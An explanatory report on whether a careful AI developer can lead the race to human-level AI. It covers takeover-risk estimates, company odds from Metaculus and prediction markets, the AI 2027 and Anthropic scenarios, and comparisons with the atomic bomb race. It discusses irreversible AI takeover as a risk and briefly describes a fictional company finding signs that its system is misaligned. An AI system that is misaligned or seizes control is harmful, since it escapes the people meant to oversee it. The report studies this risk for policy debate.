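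The group supposes that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 per cent, and thinks the limits could reduce it to around 40 per cent. These numbers are illustrative judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

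The group translates 40 per cent into an average of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. If all three run the same independent monthly risk r for T months, the total is

1 − (1 − r)^(3T).

Over 18 months, a total risk of 75 per cent corresponds to a monthly risk of about 2.5 per cent for each company, and a total of 40 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to keep its monthly risk below 0.6 per cent to hold the total at 40 per cent. At 1 per cent a month, the total would reach about 60 per cent. A longer transition is safer only if companies use the time to reduce the monthly risk enough to offset the extra months.

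When the leader slows down also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks a month of delay is worth more late in the process, when the risks are higher and capable AI systems can help with alignment. A fixed cap on research compute gains most of its time earlier. But a government that waits for the most valuable moment may miss it, and companies need to improve their security before they have anything a state would bother to steal. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start before programming is automated, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

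They think domestic limits can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement might gain years or decades. On their estimate, a lead of about a year would be worth having because it would reduce the risk substantially. But a 40 per cent chance of takeover would be disastrous by the standards of any other industry. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

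Qian objects that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She infers that the implicit target is simply a larger lead. That target has no stopping point, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. One way to get further ahead is to speed up American development by automating AI research, which is what pacing should slow. Qian thinks much of the anxiety behind the push for a larger lead concerns advantages, such as China's electricity supply, that would matter little during a slowdown.

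Bauschard asks what the lead should consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots or better cyber defences. A country that leads on a general index may still be unable to defeat an opponent's countermeasures or deploy its systems widely enough to matter. A government could set a more useful target by naming the capability it fears, such as infrastructure attacks that its defences cannot stop, and estimating how long it needs to prepare.

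### Objections to racing for the sake of safety

Some critics think no lead would be long enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no developer knows how to build superhuman AI safely with anything like current methods. If they are right, even the most careful company would cause the same disaster as a careless one, whichever got there first. They want an international halt.

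The benefit of having a careful developer win depends on how much its caution would reduce the risk. If a careful winner had a 98 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one had a 99 per cent chance, a win for the careful one would reduce the risk by one percentage point. If caution and extra time lowered the chance from 75 to 40 per cent, the reduction would be 35 points. The two sides disagree mainly about what a well-run company could achieve in a year or so.

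Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Some people at the leading companies share part of the critics' concern. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers shared safety standards, which suggests he thinks time would help.

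A separate objection is that racing increases the danger it is supposed to prevent. thezvi argues that when Anthropic races ahead to set an example, other companies follow the example but also race. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them justifies the additional racing.

A large lead by one country could provoke another to attack. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In the role-playing games described earlier, runners-up often attacked the leader for the same reason. A lead large enough to reassure American officials might therefore be more dangerous than a smaller one.

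The measures that protect the lead may also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei wants. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. But a government in a weak position may have less to offer in a negotiation, and China might be more willing to agree to limits if it could not win by refusing. AI Futures Project also thinks China might follow American limits out of concern for its own safety.

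Opponents of slowing down see the short lead as a reason to keep moving fast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would set American companies back by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. On the Institute for Progress's scale, a 2 per cent loss of compute would delay them by about three days. Better enforcement of export controls could easily gain more time than that. Sacks's argument is much stronger against a long pause, which could use up the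 whole lead.

Many supporters of pacing want something milder than a pause. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a signatory of an open letter on pacing who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That would limit an acceleration that has barely begun. Whether it would shrink the American lead depends on whether Chinese developers could accelerate without American models to learn from.

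Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei still opposes even a pause. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his dispute with those who want to stop is mainly about China; otherwise, it is about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI safely, which a longer American lead would not settle.

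## Forecasts and historical precedents of who comes first

Forecasters have given odds on which company will build human-level AI first, but none of the questions discussed here is about whether the winner will be a careful developer. Readers have to infer those odds from the odds for each company. The historical precedents are mostly races between governments to build weapons and rockets.

### Odds on the first company

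The most direct forecast is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate probabilities without betting money. The question opened in August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075.

| Developer | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
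| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| Number of forecasters | 61 | 78 |

The "everyone else" row covers xAI, Meta, every Chinese developer and every government, so these forecasters gave China less than a one-in-five chance. Alphabet still led the forecast in June, although Google's best public model was then months behind the frontier. Forecasters may have been thinking of Google's large stock of chips. Only 98 people had answered the question by October.

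In October, forecasters on Metaculus also gave an 87 per cent chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation and 11 per cent that it would come from a government project. Another group there expected a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to start in February 2028. The site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Forecasters seem to expect a national project to start before human-level AI arrives, but a company to build it first. Different people answered each question, so this may not be any one person's view.

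Manifold is a similar site where people bet play money. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets. In another, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner is whoever builds such a system and reveals it publicly before anyone else. Under that rule, a careful developer that kept its system private for six months of safety work could lose to a rival that built one later.

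### Turning company odds into odds on caution

One way to estimate the chance that a careful developer will come first is to set a minimum Future of Life Institute safety grade and add up the June odds of the companies that meet it.

| Pass mark | Companies that pass | Combined chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| C+ overall | Anthropic | 26% |
| C overall | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 81% |
| D+ on existential safety | Anthropic, OpenAI | 48% |
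| C on existential safety | None | 0% |

The result depends almost entirely on the pass mark. The method also leaves out part of the calculation. The full sum, over all companies, is

chance of a careful winner = Σ (chance the company is first) × (chance it is careful on arrival, given that it is first).

The table sets that last chance at either 0 or 1, using a grade from 2026. But the median forecast puts human-level AI four years later, and companies moved up and down the safety rankings within a single year. If caution slows a company down, it is also more likely to finish first in the futures where it has given up some of its precautions, so winning is evidence that it did.

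Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has a 60 per cent chance of still being careful if it reaches human-level AI first, OpenAI and Google 40 per cent each, and everyone else 10 per cent. The overall chance that a careful developer gets there first is then 40 per cent. If winning usually requires cutting corners, so that each of those chances halves, the overall chance is 20 per cent. Nobody has measured these inputs, and even a reliable overall figure would not show whether the winner led by a week or a year.

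### Bets on the best model

Polymarket and Kalshi users bet money on the narrower question of who will have the best model on a given date. Both markets settle by the text ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. They use the ranking without Arena's style correction, so length and formatting can help a model win.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists Polymarket's monthly winners from August 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic won eight months and Google seven. OpenAI won none, although it set four of the five records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and February 2026. These bets therefore share Arena's weakness as a measure of research ability.

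The favourites also change quickly. At the end of 2025, traders gave Google a 74 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of March and 65 per cent for the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets favor Google over OpenAI*. Anthropic won both months. Two misses don't prove the odds were bad, since an event with a 74 per cent chance doesn't happen about a quarter of the time.

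Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* reported April prices on Kalshi that implied a 51 per cent chance for Anthropic's Claude, 26 for Google's Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT. In June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 66 per cent and Google at 13. By 24 November, Google held the top three places on Arena, and traders gave it a 97 per cent chance of winning that month. If the favourite can change this much in five months, today's ranking is a weak guide to who will be ahead in 2030.

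The equivalent bet on China is Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, which pays out if a Chinese company takes sole first place on Arena at any time before the end of 2026. In May, its price implied a 9 per cent chance. Traders had staked only about $10,000 on it, compared with $36 million on the monthly market for December 2025, so a few people could have set the price.

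Forecasters are much more confident that Chinese developers will reach a level American developers have already passed. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. The frontier passed that score in about April 2026, so the group thought a lag of less than a year was likely. In April its forecasters had also estimated when an open-source model would match Anthropic's Mythos. Their average was 15 December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced the model, but estimates ranged from one month to almost 26 months after the announcement.

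### A fictional leader

Scenarios tell one possible story in detail, usually without estimating its probability. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project later explained that in this story China trails by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up, despite stealing algorithmic secrets and finished models.

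The gaps in the scenario have held up fairly well so far. OpenAI and Google set seven records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between April 2025 and February 2026, from o3 to GPT-5.3 Codex. Another company matched each record after a median of 3.7 months, and five of the seven took between three and nine months to match. Chinese companies took a median of 7.1 months and matched only three of the seven within six months, so the scenario put China slightly too close. These dates cover released models, while much of the race in the scenario takes place inside companies.

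Other parts of the story fit events less well. OpenBrain keeps its lead throughout, whereas the leading real company has changed repeatedly. The AI Futures Project also assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 and that one national project would eventually have 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. At the end of 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were still separate companies and short of chips. Distillation was the best-documented way of copying American models, and there was no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

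OpenBrain leads in both of the scenario's endings, so who comes first doesn't determine the outcome. The endings diverge when the company finds signs that its system is misaligned and has to choose between slowing down and pressing on.

If the United States keeps enforcing its chip controls poorly, the AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expects a substantial lead that lasts until 2035 or later. Metaculus's median date for general AI is November 2030, so if both forecasts are right and enforcement doesn't improve, human-level AI will arrive when the United States has almost no lead.

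### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026 whose outcomes depend on the same policies. In one, Washington tightens chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China can't match the 2028 breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

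Anthropic gives no odds for either scenario, and it has a commercial interest in the policies that lead to the better one. The two scenarios also leave out other plausible outcomes, such as tight controls that fail because Chinese chips improve faster than expected, or a large American lead despite weak controls.

Events since May have been mixed. In July, Kimi K3 cut the measured lag to less than five months, close to the worse scenario. In November, the United States restricted China's access to rented chips, one of the changes Anthropic had asked for.

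In the happier scenario, a few American companies are at the frontier, but the gaps between them are unspecified, so we don't know how much time a careful one would have.

### Gaps in earlier technology races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, collected dates for several strategic technologies in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to know how likely one project was to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The dates for the first three countries in each race are below, with the gaps calculated from them.

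| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third | Gap from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | UK, 1952 | 7 years |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year | UK, 1957 | 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | US, 1958 | 1 year | France, 1965 | 8 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | US, 1961 | Under 1 year | China, 2003 | 42 years |
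| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year | UK, 1968 | 9 years |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years | UK, 1979 | 9 years |

The median gap between first and second is about a year, though counting in whole years obscures some much shorter gaps. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik, and its first astronaut made a suborbital flight about three weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth.

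Some entries depend on definitions. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. Counting from that test makes the gap three years instead of one. Claims to have built human-level AI will be even more open to this kind of dispute.

The third country was at least five years behind the first in every race. A leader with one serious competitor can try to reach an agreement with it. In AI, several American companies and at least one Chinese company have been within about seven months of the frontier.

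Bostrom thought the importance of a gap between projects depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, a rival a few months behind would probably arrive too late to matter. If it took years, several projects would probably go through it together. If it took months, either could happen. Today's gaps are three to seven months, so if the transition takes about a year, AI developers are in that middle case.

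### The atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union became the second country to test one 49 months later, in August 1949. This is the second-longest lead in the table, after the one in multiple warheads, and a rare case where historians know what both sides were doing.

Espionage shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. The American lead would then have been six or seven years, so spying shortened it by roughly two or three. 80,000 Hours says distillation halves China's expected lag in AI, which is a larger proportional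 effect.

The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb after starting its full-scale programme in August 1945, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers had the stolen design and knew the bomb would work, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Nuclear material was the bottleneck, much as chips are for Chinese AI developers.

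American officials overestimated how long their nuclear lead would last. In the summer of 1949, intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one that August. A leader that had planned its precautions around the analysts' estimate would have had almost four years less than it expected.

The wartime race with Germany is closer to the situation described in plans for a careful leader. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists urged the American government to act because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the remaining scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the American team did in Chicago in December 1942. The Allies didn't know that the German programme was years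 behind theirs.

Allied investigators found the evidence in captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because the danger that had justified his work was gone. Very few of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its bomb ten weeks later.

The Manhattan Project shows that a project begun out of fear of a rival can continue after that rival is gone. By the time Germany was no longer a threat, the project had factories, a large staff and a government expecting results. A leading AI company would have investors and customers as well. But the war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so this case does not show that nobody would ever stop.

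The four years that followed are also relevant to Anthropic's claim that talks with China would go best from a position of strength. In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan let the Americans keep their bombs until inspections were in place. A large lead did not produce an agreement then, though one failed negotiation cannot settle the question. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.

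### How well the bomb matches AI

Los Alamos could keep its work on the Manhattan Project secret because nobody outside the government needed to use the product. AI companies pay for their chips partly by selling access to their models, which gives rivals a chance to distil those models by training their own on the outputs.

Copying is also easier in AI. Fuchs's information was useful only to a state that could produce plutonium, but stolen model weights need only ordinary AI chips to run. In this respect, the four-year nuclear lead probably overstates how long a leading AI developer would stay ahead.

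The American government also had no domestic competitor, so it could have slowed the Manhattan Project without worrying that another American organisation would finish first. A careful AI company that slows down alone does have to worry about domestic competitors.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, describes the range of views on how urgent the race is. At one end are the White House's AI plan and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. At the other is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has urged caution because society may not be ready. Brin and Hassabis work for the same company, which is another reason to doubt odds that classify a developer as cautious or not by its name alone.

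The RAND report doesn't forecast who will win. It models two identical countries, exactly one of which develops AGI. The winner receives a benefit A and the other country receives B, its benefit from adopting the technology later. If acting faster raises a country's chance of being first by Δp, the expected gain from speed is

Δp × (A − B),

which the country weighs against the added risk. When followers can copy cheaply, B moves closer to A and racing makes less sense. If the first country could use its system to stop others from catching up, B would be small and the temptation to race much stronger. Much of the disagreement about urgency is about which of these cases human-level AI will resemble.

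The model applies only if there is a definite moment when one side has won. With the bomb, that moment was the first successful explosion. Anthropic argues that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line in AI, and expects a continuing contest in which adoption and distribution matter as well as having the best AI model. If Anthropic is right, a careful developer that reached human-level AI first could still have to spend years protecting its lead or persuading others to be careful.

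A nuclear test was also hard to hide. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet explosion within days, and President Truman announced it in September 1949. A developer could train a human-level system inside a data centre without leaving a comparable trace, so a careful leader that had stopped to work on safety might not find out that a rival had overtaken it.
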